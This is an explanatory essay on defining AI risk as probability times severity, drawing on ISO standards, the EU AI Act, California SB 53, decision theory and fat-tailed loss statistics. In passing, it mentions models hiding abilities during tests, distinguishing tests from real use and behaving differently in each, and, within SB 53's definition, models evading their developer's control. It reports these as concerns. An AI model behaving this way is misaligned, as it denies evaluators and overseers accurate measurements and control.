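# Is Probability Times Severity the Right Definition of Risk for Advanced AI?

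## What AI rules and safety engineers mean by risk

In everyday speech, risk is the possibility that something bad will happen. People who manage dangerous technology need a more exact definition, because they have to compare dangers and judge when a plant, an aircraft or a medical device is safe enough to use. Decades ago, safety engineers settled on a working definition that combines how probable a harm is with how bad it would be. The people who write rules for artificial intelligence have largely adopted it.

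Many people go further and multiply probability by severity. Under this product definition, risk is expected harm, which is the sum of each possible outcome's severity multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of 1,000 deaths then counts the same as one certain death, because both come to one expected death. It is far from clear whether this definition suits advanced AI, since some of the harms that worry people most would be rare, unprecedented and hard even to describe.

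The word "risk" already had several technical meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Risk* separates five: an unwanted event that may or may not occur, the cause of such an event, its probability, its expectation value (probability times severity, which entered risk analysis with a 1975 study of nuclear reactors), and a situation in which someone decides with known probabilities. So two experts arguing about "the risk from this model" may not realize at first that they mean different things: an engineered epidemic, the model itself, a 2 per cent chance, or a number of expected deaths.

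### The basic vocabulary

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51, which two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, publish for people who draft safety standards. Guide 51 defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm", and harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. For example, a model that can guide a beginner through making a nerve agent is a hazard, and the poisoning of a crowd with that agent is a harm. Severity is how bad the harm is, and assessors may express it in deaths, in money or as a score. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated the severity of AI risks from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

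Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that most public estimates measure what a model can do, which is only a hazard, or source of risk. To estimate the risk from a model that scores high on a virology test, for example, assessors must also work out who would misuse it, whether they would succeed, and how many people they would hurt.

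"Probability" can mean a frequency, which is how often an event occurs, or would occur, in repeated trials. For example, a company can count how many of a million chats contain a wrong dose for a medicine. Probability can also mean a degree of belief, which expresses an assessor's state of knowledge about an event, including a one-time event. A forecaster who puts 3 per cent on someone using AI to start an epidemic before 2030 is stating a degree of belief, because there are no repeated trials to count.

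The difference between frequentist and Bayesian probability matters most for harms that have not happened yet. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) observe that a frequentist may assign probability zero to a harm that has never appeared in the data. A Bayesian would not, because a Bayesian starts with a prior degree of belief and revises it as evidence comes in. They add that the frequentist approach creates a bad incentive, since a company using it can keep its estimated risk at zero by collecting less data.

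Even a frequency means little unless the event is specified. Gasiola and colleagues note that the chance of one exchange with a chatbot causing harm may be tiny, while the chance that at least one exchange with the same chatbot causes harm within a year is large. Suppose the chance per exchange is one in a hundred million and people hold a billion exchanges a year. The company should then expect about ten harmful exchanges a year, and if the exchanges are independent, the chance of at least one is above 99.99 per cent.

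Uncertainty has two sources. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance. Many chatbots, for example, pick their words partly at random, so the same question can get a sound answer today and a dangerous one tomorrow. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and people could in principle reduce it by learning more. For example, a particular model either can or cannot hide an ability during tests, but its developer may not know which.

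Touzet and colleagues judge that the uncertainty about advanced AI is largely epistemic. The historical record is short, outsiders have little access to the models, and developers produce these systems by fitting billions of numbers to data, without a design that explains how the result works. Engineers face a milder version of this problem with new components. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the failure rate of a component with a long, well-documented record with experts' estimates for a new type of component. Both might be 1 in 10,000, and a reader who saw only the figure could not tell which kind of evidence it was based on.

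### The official definitions

In ISO/IEC Guide 51, risk is the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm" and how severe that harm is. The phrase is older than any AI law. The entry *risk* (2013) in the IEC's online dictionary of technical terms credits it to the guide's 1999 edition. A note to the current definition breaks the probability into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. For an AI model, these might be how many people can use it, whether one of them gets dangerous help from it, and whether a supplier or the police can stop that person in time.

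The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines risk in almost the same words as Guide 51. Article 3(2), as given on the European Commission's page *Article 3*, adds only a "the" and an "an". None of Article 3's 68 definitions is for harm, but other articles refer to health, safety and fundamental rights, and Gasiola and colleagues also count democracy and the rule of law among the protected interests. The same formula therefore has to cover both physical injuries, such as a broken arm, and violations of rights, such as an unfair trial.

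Neither text contains the word "multiply", and multiplication is only one of many ways to combine quantities. The European Parliament's draft of the Act, as held by Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology law, defined "significant risk" as the result of a "combination" of severity, intensity, probability and duration, together with the ability to affect one person, many people or a particular group. Those factors would be hard to multiply together. Britain's product safety regulator, OPSS, calls risk "a function of the level of a hazard and the likelihood" that it will cause harm, and a function can be any rule that turns the two inputs into one output.

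ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the general standard numbered ISO 31000, defines risk differently, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect can be good or bad. The objectives are those of whichever organisation applies the standard. For a company about to release a model, the chance of winning the market is as much a part of its risk as the chance that a stranger gets hurt. The company may make public safety one of its objectives, but the definition doesn't require it to.

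That is a poor fit for a technology whose worst effects would fall on outsiders. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) borrows the sequence of steps from ISO 31000 but gives priority to Guide 51 for content, because Guide 51 is about protecting human life and physical integrity. Touzet and colleagues also give priority to Guide 51, arguing that AI risk reaches beyond the developer to society.

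Scientific advice to governments follows the Guide 51 tradition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that more than 100 experts helped shape, defines risk in its glossary as "the combination of the probability and severity of a harm".

The AI Act has a further term, "systemic risk", for the most capable models. Article 3(65) defines it as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they have actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the companies and products that build on a model. The definition requires no probability beyond "reasonably foreseeable".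 The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. On a literal reading, a model that could help with a bioweapon would no longer count as having high-impact capabilities once newer models overtook it, even though it could help just as much as before.

Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" to mean almost the opposite of what the Act means, and they warn readers about the difference. Their glossary defines these as risks that come from the way AI changes behaviour, organisations and society, "rather than directly from AI capabilities". Widespread job losses fit this definition. They classify help with a bioweapon, a central case of systemic risk under the Act's wording, as malicious use.

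California took yet another approach in SB 53, a law on the largest AI developers that it enacted in September 2025. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI legislation, defines "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few listed things:

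- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes harm from information that is already public in much the same form, as well as lawful activity of the federal government.

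This definition sets a minimum severity but no minimum probability, unless "foreseeable and material" counts as one. It also uses the word "risk", which the law's list of definitions doesn't explain. Lawmakers could have chosen a different minimum severity. An earlier version of the bill set it at 100 people, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Any minimum for a single incident ignores harm that adds up across incidents. A thousand separate incidents that injured ten people each would hurt 10,000 people and fall outside the definition, while one incident with 51 victims could fall inside it. Judged by expected harm, the thousand incidents would be a far greater concern.

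### Concept, description and decision rule

The definitions are hard to compare partly because they serve different purposes. A definition may supply a concept of what risk is, a way to describe risk so that one person can write it down and another can check it, or a rule for deciding what to do.

ISO defines the concept of risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and covers its description in a separate note, which says that people usually express risk in terms of sources, potential events, consequences and likelihood. Likelihood may be objective or subjective, and expressed in words or numbers. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026), which develops a formal vocabulary for describing AI systems under the Act, combines the concept and the description in one sentence. It defines risk as a "state of uncertainty associated with an AI system" with the potential to cause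 harm, which assessors express through risk sources, consequences, impacts, likelihood and severity.

Guide 51 separates estimating risk from deciding whether to accept it. It defines tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values, and "risk evaluation" as the step of checking whether a danger exceeds that level. Two regulators could therefore agree on every probability and severity and still disagree about releasing a model. California's threshold of 50 people is also best read as a rule for action, since it determines which dangers a large developer must plan for without measuring how great any of them is. The capability thresholds in AI companies' own safety frameworks are similar rules, under which certain levels of AI ability trigger set safeguards.

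The product definition tends to combine all three. Risk is expected harm, the description is a single number, and the obvious rule is to deal with the largest number first. But a person can accept one part and reject another. An insurer may set prices using expected losses and still decline to cover a disaster that would bankrupt it. Likewise, a critic who shows that an average is a bad guide to action has weakened the rule but hasn't shown that the average is worthless as part of a description.

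For AI systems, a safety case often has to connect a description of risk to a decision. A safety case uses evidence to argue, step by step, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The developer usually writes it. Bengio and colleagues note that developers or regulators can then use it to make decisions, such as whether to deploy the system.

### Why advanced AI is a hard case

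Losses from AI may be heavy-tailed, meaning that rare, extreme cases make up most of the total. Suppose 999 AI incidents cost $1 million each and one costs $100 billion. The single incident accounts for about 99 per cent of the damage. An analyst who had seen only the other 999 would put the average cost at $1 million instead of about $101 million. Touzet and colleagues give heavy tails, sparse data and rapid change as reasons to keep revising any model of AI risk.

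Data on advanced AI are sparse because the technology is new. Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on AI safety, because the technology changes too fast for one to form. Governments therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may lock in measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed. Testing before release is less reassuring than it was, since models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. Guide 51 equates being safe with protection from "recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm". That is reasonable for a toaster, whose faults engineers have had a century to learn, but much of the worry about a new kind of AI model concerns hazards that nobody has recognised.

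The events are also hard to specify. People can use a general-purpose model in more ways than its developer could list or test, whereas a toaster has one intended use and a handful of foreseeable misuses. What the model can do depends on the prompt, the tools users connect to it and the software around it. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations don't systematically list misuse scenarios.

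Harms can be just as hard to measure. According to Gasiola and colleagues, the European Commission concluded in its impact assessment for the AI Act that effects on fundamental rights could not be quantified, at least in money. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* ran into the same difficulty when it asked experts about risks to the welfare of AI systems. Its severity scale covered ten areas of harm, none of which directly treated an AI system as something that could be harmed. It told the experts to use the column for human and civil rights and adjust it for AI, and then left this risk out of the chart of results.

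## Probability times severity: the case for it and what it leaves open

For a single event, the product definition needs only two numbers. If an event E has probability P(E) and severity s(E), its expected harm is P(E) × s(E). When several things could go wrong, an assessor works out the product for each and adds the results:

Expected harm = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Σ means "sum over every possible event", and the events should be mutually exclusive so that the same harm doesn't count twice. Gasiola and colleagues call this sum the most straightforward reading of the "combination" of probability and severity in the AI Act.

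TU Delft's engineering textbook *Definition of Risk* explains that engineers generally state probability per year and often state damage in money, so multiplying the two gives a risk in euros per year. A 1 per cent yearly chance of a €5 million flood is a risk of €50,000 a year. The textbook also splits the probability into the chance of a high river, the chance that the dike breaks if the river is high, and the chance of a given number of deaths if the dike breaks. Hydrologists, dike engineers and evacuation planners can then each estimate the part they know about.

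### Why people use it

Expected harm puts very different dangers on one scale. Schneier, in *Terrorist Attacks and Comparable Risks, Part 1*, compares terrorism with home appliances, which kill about 200 people a year in the United States, and commercial aviation, which kills 103. Americans are twice as likely to die in a natural disaster as in a terrorist attack, and nearly a thousand times as likely to die in an accident. Someone who wants to spend more on counter-terrorism than on appliance safety has to give a reason other than annual deaths.

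People can also compare expected harm with the cost of a precaution. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* does this for American domestic security, where extra spending totalled more than $1 trillion in the decade after the September 2001 attacks. It concludes that the extra measures would be worth their cost only if they stopped 1,667 attacks a year that would otherwise have succeeded. It also criticizes officials for "probability neglect", which included planning for worst cases and adding probabilities that they should have multiplied. If a plot needs both a working bomb and a way past the guards, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance, the plot has a 1 per cent chance of success, but adding the two gives 20 per cent. AI regulators also need a way to decide when a safeguard costs too much, and they could never do so by looking only at severity.

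Expected harms are also easy to add up. If the total damage from ten AI models is the sum of the damage from each, the expected total is the sum of the ten expected figures, even if one hacker could bring down all ten at once. Adding up ten worst cases, however, gives the worst case for the group only if all ten can happen together.

The definition works best when someone can pool many independent losses. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of losing $10 million because an AI agent fails. Each company's expected loss is $100,000. If the failures are independent, the insurer should expect about 100 claims a year, give or take 10, and pay about $1 billion. A premium of $130,000 per company would cover the claims in nearly every year.

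Now suppose that all 10,000 companies use agents built on the same model, and the agents fail together or not at all. The expected bill is still $1 billion, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100. In the remaining year it owes $100 billion, having collected $1.3 billion in premiums.

Insurers already worry about many AI losses happening at once. Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge* cites Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who thinks the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss from one company's misfiring agent, but not an upstream failure that causes a thousand losses at once. The insurer Chubb has agreed to cover some AI incidents, but excludes events that could cause widespread incidents simultaneously. A report that Kalinich co-wrote presents a scenario, not a forecast, in which a severe AI event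 causes about $100 billion in direct losses, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*.

Philosophers once defended averages similarly, arguing that people who follow them do better in the long run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) reports that such arguments have fallen somewhat out of favour. They are also limited here because they depend on a long series of decisions, which a large enough early loss would cut short for a company or a society.

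### Three dangers worth $100 million each

To illustrate the difficulties, suppose a company is about to release an AI model. In any year, at most one of three bad things happens: criminals use the model for a wave of fraud, attackers use it to shut down a power grid, or someone uses it to engineer a pandemic.

| Scenario | Probability per year | Damage | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
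| Fraud | 0.5 | $200 million | $100 million |
| Grid attack | 0.01 | $10 billion | $100 million |
| Engineered pandemic | 0.0001 | $1 trillion | $100 million |

The expected harm totals $300 million a year, so the release passes a simple cost-benefit test if it brings benefits worth $400 million a year. By the same formula, a safeguard that halves the probability of fraud is worth $50 million a year, and so is one that halves the probability of a pandemic.

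No year would cost exactly $300 million. About 49 per cent of years would cost nothing, 50 per cent would cost $200 million, and the remaining 1 per cent or so would cost at least $10 billion. Over ten years, if the years are independent, the company would be almost certain to see at least one wave of fraud and would have about a one in a thousand chance of seeing the pandemic. It could therefore check its fraud estimate against experience, but a decade without a pandemic would give it almost no evidence about whether the true annual probability was 0.0001 or ten times that.

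The risk consultants Kaplan and Garrick, in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), object to defining risk as probability times consequence. They write that multiplying the two equates a rare disaster with a common nuisance, which are "clearly not the same thing at all". They would define risk as "probability and consequence" instead, and keep the whole set of scenarios with their likelihoods and damages. When there are several scenarios, the product definition reduces that set to its average, and they think a single number is not enough to communicate risk. TU Delft uses the expected value as its main definition but concedes that readers can't tell from it whether a risk comes from many small losses or a few enormous ones.

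### Can risk aversion rescue the average?

Defenders of averages can reply by averaging how bad the losses are instead of their dollar amounts. Expected utility theory assigns each outcome x a utility u(x), a number for how good the outcome is for the person deciding, and ranks choices by Σ p × u(x). If each extra dollar is worth less to that person than the one before, the person is averse to risk, and a loss of $1 trillion is more than 5,000 times as bad as a loss of $200 million. The pandemic then comes out worse than the fraud.

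How much worse the pandemic is than the fraud depends on the shape of the curve. A common choice is to make utility the logarithm of wealth. If a society with $100 trillion loses $1 trillion, or 1 per cent of its wealth, the logarithm falls by 0.01005, instead of the 0.01 that a straight line would give. The pandemic therefore counts for only about 0.5 per cent more than the fraud. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual measure of risk aversion, the Arrow–Pratt measure, as −u″(x)/u′(x), which compares how fast the curve bends with how steeply it rises. For the logarithm this equals 1 divided by wealth, so a very rich society is almost risk-neutral about losses that are a small share of its wealth.

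On a steeper curve, where badness rises with the square of the damage, the pandemic counts for 5,000 times as much as the fraud. The product definition doesn't specify which curve a regulator should use.

Expected loss also depends on whose losses the assessor counts. A company with $12 billion can't lose $1 trillion, so its own expected loss from the pandemic is at most $1.2 million a year, however cautious its managers are. For risk aversion to protect the public, someone has to apply it to the public's losses, not just the company's.

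Steep curves also cause problems. The economist Matthew Rabin proved that if expected utility explains mild caution about small bets, it also implies absurd caution about large ones. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a person would turn down a coin toss between losing $100 and winning $110 at any level of wealth. Expected utility theory then implies that this person would turn down a coin toss between losing $1,000 and winning any sum, however large.

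Deaths are harder to handle than money, because many people think that each death should count the same. Compare a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies with a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die. The expected number of deaths is 0.001 in the first case and 0.0005 in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that anyone who values deaths equally and maximizes expected utility must prefer the second case, and so cannot give disasters extra weight. They could count the fiftieth death for more than the first, but then they would no longer value deaths equally.

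Some philosophers conclude that caution about gambles is separate from the value of the outcomes. Two people might both prefer one cup of coffee to a coin toss for two cups or none. One can't tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but wants to be sure of having one. Expected utility theory has to describe both with the same flattening utility curve, as if each valued the second cup less than the first.

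The philosopher Lara Buchak's alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, gives the second person a separate function for how much weight to put on better and worse outcomes. One such function squares the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome. If it is applied to each danger in the example separately, and every dollar is valued equally, the fraud counts as $150 million, the grid attack as $199 million and the pandemic as $200 million. Critics reply that people who follow rules like this can contradict their own earlier plans or turn down free information.

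Appealing to risk aversion helps more with making decisions than with describing risks. A regulator who uses a suitable utility curve no longer has to treat the fraud and the pandemic alike. But expected utility is still one number, and some other pair of very different dangers will have the same value. A reader who sees only that number can't recover the probabilities and damages behind it, so Kaplan and Garrick's complaint about communication still applies.

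### The probability of what?

Each input that the example has so far taken as given depends on a choice. For probability, Gasiola and colleagues point out that one can measure the chance of harm in one exchange or the chance of harm at any time in a year.

Suppose people have two billion exchanges a year with the model in the example. If the exchanges are independent, a 50 per cent yearly chance of at least one big fraud corresponds to a chance of about one in 2.9 billion per exchange. Both figures describe the same model, but a company that wanted to sound reassuring could publish the per-exchange figure. The choice of unit also affects the expected harm. Some years would have two or more frauds, so the expected number is about 0.69 a year. If each fraud costs $200 million, the expected harm is $139 million a year, compared with $100 million if the assessor counts at most one fraud a year.

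An assessment can miss small harms in the same way. Gasiola and colleagues warn that an assessor who looks at one social media post at a time could rate a platform as low-risk, even though the harm to mental health accumulates across many posts and readers.

Even when assessors agree on which event to measure, they can interpret the same evidence more or less cautiously. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 tests and finds no harmful answers. The observed frequency is zero. A Bayesian who began by treating every possible rate as equally likely would estimate the chance at about 1 in 3,000. Someone who uses the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval would estimate about 1 in 1,000. If people use the model a million times a year and each harmful answer does $10,000 of damage, the expected harm is zero, $3.3 million or $10 million a year, respectively. Gasiola and colleagues recommend that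 assessors report estimates under several interpretations, since no single one is right for every purpose.

### Severity without a common unit

Multiplying probability by severity requires a number for severity, and adding up the results makes sense only if every harm is measured in the same unit. The usual unit is money. Money suits property loss, though even there an owner may value a family home at far more than its market price. It is much less suited to measuring harm to freedom of expression or the rule of law. When someone monitors a person's private messages, the harm may be that the person fears what will happen next or stops writing about certain things, and neither harm has a market price.

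Courts do sometimes put a monetary value on harm. Gasiola and colleagues cite *Bindl v Commission*, in which an EU court ordered the European Commission to pay €400 to a man whose personal data it had unlawfully sent to a third country. The court set that amount to compensate one person, and it would be a strange basis for deciding how many unlawful transfers are as bad as one wrongful imprisonment.

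Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms instead. Each time a court decides that data protection outweighs a company's freedom to do business, it reveals part of the ranking, and enough decisions could reveal much of the rest. They also mention coarse scales, such as low, medium, high and very high, in which each level is a fixed multiple of the one below.

A ranking of severities is useful, but multiplying it by a probability requires more information. Suppose danger A has a probability of 0.5 and a severity of level 2, and danger B has a probability of 0.2 and a severity of level 4. If the four levels score 1, 2, 3 and 4, A's risk is 1.0 and B's is 0.8. If each level is twice as bad as the one before, the levels score 1, 2, 4 and 8, and B's risk rises to 1.6 while A's stays at 1.0. Both scales put the severities in the same order. To choose between them, an assessor needs to know how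 much worse one harm is than another, and a court that only decides which of two rights prevails doesn't provide that information.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) takes a real example from earlier work by the risk analyst Tony Cox and colleagues. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military safety standard, both would arguably get the top score for frequency. The one-ounce spill would be rated negligible in severity and medium overall, and the ten-pound spill would be rated high overall. Yet the small spills add up to more than 52 pounds a week, over five times as much as the large one.

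### Three ways to combine them

Gasiola and colleagues compare several ways to read the AI Act's word "combination", and these can give opposite answers about the same system.

If "combination" means expected harm, a regulator sets a limit and acts on any danger whose expected harm exceeds it. With a limit of $150 million for each danger, the regulator in the example would act on none of the three. An extreme harm can fall into the minimal-risk category if its probability is low enough, which Gasiola and colleagues call the approach's blind spot.

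A balancing analysis weighs the expected harm against the system's benefits, and the harm a rule would prevent against the burden on companies and regulators. Suppose the release in the example has an expected harm of $300 million a year but brings only $250 million in benefits. Without regulation, its expected harm exceeds its benefits by $50 million. If safety requirements cost $90 million and cut the expected harm to $120 million, the benefits exceed the remaining harm and the cost of the requirements by $40 million, so regulating the release is better than banning it. Balancing is a better guide to regulation than expected harm alone, but it still depends on the estimate of expected harm and every choice made in calculating it.

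Under a severity-first approach, the regulator first estimates how bad each harm would be, then studies probability only for harms above a cut-off. With a cut-off of $50 billion, the regulator would study only the pandemic further. A probability-first regulator who ignored anything below 1 in 1,000 would study the fraud and the grid attack but not the pandemic.

Gasiola and colleagues argue that the EU AI Act combines balancing with a severity-first approach. As an example of the severity-first approach, they cite the Act's ban on police use of real-time facial recognition and similar systems in public places. With some exceptions, the ban applies regardless of how likely harm is. Balancing explains why the Act bans AI that infers emotions at work but permits it for medical or security purposes.

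Another ban gives less clear support for severity-first. It covers AI that exploits vulnerable people, but applies only if the system causes significant harm or is "reasonably likely" to. Gasiola and colleagues plausibly treat this likelihood test as a second step that follows a judgement of severity, but the text would also fit a regulator who weighed both together. Severity-first also needs probability at some point, because people can imagine a catastrophe involving almost any capable AI system. A regulator who considered only severity would have to treat nearly all of these systems as top priorities.

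This freedom matters because companies do much of the assessing. The Act lists sensitive uses of AI, such as helping judges to interpret the law, and presumes that systems for those uses are high-risk. A provider can avoid that category by concluding that its system poses no significant risk. Gasiola and colleagues find that the Commission has published no specific method for calculating risk, from its original impact assessment to its recent guidelines. They warn of "risk hacking", in which companies pick whichever interpretation gives the lowest estimate of risk.

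A company could understate its risk without inventing any data. It could quote the probability per exchange, use the bottom of a confidence interval, and count only harms with a market price. Because the formula is a product, modest understatements compound. A company that halves its estimates of the number of people exposed, the chance of harm to each, and the severity of that harm reports one-eighth of the risk. Other definitions can be abused too, but a single final figure makes it especially hard for an outsider to see which inputs were understated.

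### Opponents who adapt

All three dangers in the example involve people's choices, and people, unlike earthquakes, can respond to a risk assessment. This issue came up in American counter-terrorism, where the Department of Homeland Security used the formula "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence". Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds, and consequence is the damage if it does.

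Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, criticises the formula on several grounds, including that it ignores correlations among its factors. Suppose a power company's defences are down half of the time. When they are up, the chance of an attack in a given month (threat) is 0.2 and the chance that it succeeds (vulnerability) is 0.1. When they are down, attackers notice, and the chances rise to 0.8 and 0.9. Threat and vulnerability both average 0.5, which gives a product of 0.25. The true monthly chance of a successful attack is 0.37, because attacks are more likely when the defences are down, which is also when they are more likely to succeed.

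Barry Ezell and colleagues defended the formula, calling expected consequences "a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk" (quoted in Brown and Cox, 2011, *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*). They saw no fundamental difference between estimating the probability of an attack and that of a natural disaster, since every probability depends on what the assessor currently knows.

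Brown and Cox answer that the attacker's knowledge matters more. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by probability, and the attacker finds out. An attacker who expects heavy defences against the top two, and thinks the bottom two are too unlikely to work, will choose the third. The attacker's knowledge of the ranking has then made it wrong. A different attacker might trust the experts and choose the attack the experts think is most likely to succeed, which would make any ranking come true, even a random one.

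Secrecy doesn't solve the problem, as Brown and Cox show with a worked example. An attacker will attempt either plan A, with a 30 per cent chance of success, or plan B, with a 60 per cent chance. Success would kill a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, cutting its deaths to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting the deaths from either to 200,000. Plan B looks better for the attacker, so a defender using a conventional analysis would predict B and spend the whole budget protecting against it.

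But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. There is a 60 per cent chance that it would, and the attacker uses it. Otherwise the attacker turns to A, which succeeds 30 per cent of the time. Protecting only against B now saves 540,000 lives on average, and protecting lightly against both saves 576,000. The best defence therefore depends on what the attacker can learn, as the expected deaths in each case show:

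| Defence | Attacker learns nothing | Attacker can test B | Attacker can test A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy against A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| Heavy against B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Light against both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

The last column assumes that the attacker chooses A if both attacks would work, and doesn't attack if neither would. A defender who doesn't know which column applies can't determine the probability of an attack on A. Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence whose worst expected loss is smallest, which here means light protection against both. But if the attacker can learn nothing, light protection against both leads to 60,000 more expected deaths than heavy protection against B.

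Past data can mislead a defender as well. In another of Brown and Cox's invented cases, 46 per cent of type A attacks have succeeded and only 11 per cent of type B, so the defender strengthens defences against A. The totals don't separate elite attackers from ordinary ones, but the attackers know that their elite members succeed in 50 per cent of type A attacks and 91 per cent of type B, and their ordinary members in 5 per cent and 10 per cent. Type B is easier for both groups, and looks harder only because ordinary members carried out nearly all of the type B attacks. Defences that push attackers from A to B would roughly double each group's success rate.

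These examples are compatible with using expected harm to compare defences, since Brown and Cox's own figures of 540,000 and 576,000 are averages. The mistake is to fix the probabilities before choosing a defence. Ezell and colleagues could accept this and model what the attacker might learn. Cox recommends something similar, in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and uses those predictions to choose one.

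In the example, the 0.01 probability of a grid attack therefore depends on which requests the AI company blocks, what it publishes about its safeguards, and what attackers can discover by trying. If the company blocks help with attacks on power grids, some attackers may turn to water systems, and the expected losses from those attacks would offset part of the $100 million the company thought it had saved. Similarly, if a model can tell tests from real use and behaves differently in each, the rate of misbehaviour measured in tests may be a poor estimate of the rate after release.

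## Fat-tailed harms and averages that do not settle

The three dangers above each had a single damage figure, such as $200 million for a wave of fraud, but real incidents of the same kind vary in size. The cost of car accidents varies within limits, so a few thousand records give a good estimate of the average. If a few incidents are thousands or millions of times as large as the rest, however, the average may keep jumping as new records come in, and in some cases no finite average exists. The same problem applies to expected harm because it is an average.

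### The Pareto distribution

Risk analysts often model very uneven losses with the Pareto distribution. If m is the smallest loss, the probability that a loss X exceeds an amount x is:

P(X > x) = (m/x)^a, for any x above m

The exponent a determines how quickly large losses become rare. Suppose the smallest loss is $1 million. If a = 2, one loss in a million exceeds $1 billion. If a = 1, one in a thousand does.

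*Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (Chen, Embrechts and Wang, 2024) gives a mathematical reason for using this kind of model. As the threshold rises, the distribution of losses above it can converge only to a generalized Pareto distribution. Generalized Pareto distributions can have thin or fat tails, so this result doesn't show that any particular kind of loss is fat-tailed.

For a quantity that is never negative, the mean equals the area under the curve of P(X > x). Every loss is at least m, so the curve has a height of 1 from 0 to m, and that part has an area of m. The rest is the integral of (m/x)^a from m upwards, which comes to m/(a − 1) if a is above 1. Together they give:

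Mean = m + m/(a − 1) = am/(a − 1)

If a is 1 or less, the area is infinite. At a = 1, the range from $1 million to $10 million adds $2.3 million to the mean, and every later tenfold range adds the same amount. Each loss is still finite, but the average of the recorded losses tends to keep rising as more are recorded.

When a is close to 1, small changes in it have large effects on the mean, which is 2m at a = 2, 11m at a = 1.1 and 21m at a = 1.05. The median hardly changes, from $1.88 million at a = 1.1 to $1.94 million at a = 1.05, so ordinary incidents give an analyst little help in distinguishing the two values of a. An analyst who estimated a at 1.1 from 100 losses would have a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.88 to 1.32. The mean is just over $4 million at the upper end of that interval and infinite at the lower end.

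### Why past losses understate the average

At a = 1.1, losses above $1 billion account for half of the $11 million mean, but only about one loss in 2,000 is that large. A set of 100 records has a 95 per cent chance of including no loss of that size, in which case its expected average is about $5.5 million, half the true mean.

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) warn AI risk analysts about the related mistake of assuming that the worst event so far is the worst that can happen. They call this the Lucretius problem.

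In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) tried to correct for extremes missing from the history of epidemics. They collected 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The mean toll was 4.9 million deaths, while the median was only 76,000. Because a death toll cannot exceed the world population, they used a formula to stretch the limited range of possible tolls into an unlimited one. They fitted a tail to the stretched data, with an exponent of about 0.6, and converted the result back. The corrected mean was 7 million deaths, 43 per cent above the historical mean. The exponent is uncertain, and their data are also compatible with a value above 1.

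War deaths show a similar pattern. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) applies the same method to 565 armed conflicts and puts the true mean at at least 1.5 times the historical average.

Cirillo and Taleb therefore object to comparing deaths from epidemics with deaths from car accidents or falls from ladders. Deaths from ladder falls won't rise a thousandfold next year, but deaths from infectious disease could. If terrorism has a fat tail, the same objection applies to Schneier's comparison of terrorism with home appliances, because a decade of annual death counts is good evidence about the risk from appliances but much weaker evidence about the risk from attacks.

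### Capping the damage

An infinite mean can't be literally true of damage on a finite planet. Suppose a regulator sets a cap, and counts any loss that would exceed it as equal to the cap. With a smallest loss of $1 million, the mean becomes:

| Exponent a | No cap | Cap of $1 trillion | Cap of $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| 1.1 | $11 million | $8.5 million | $9.4 million |
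| 1.05 | $21 million | $11.0 million | $13.0 million |
| 1 | infinite | $14.8 million | $19.4 million |
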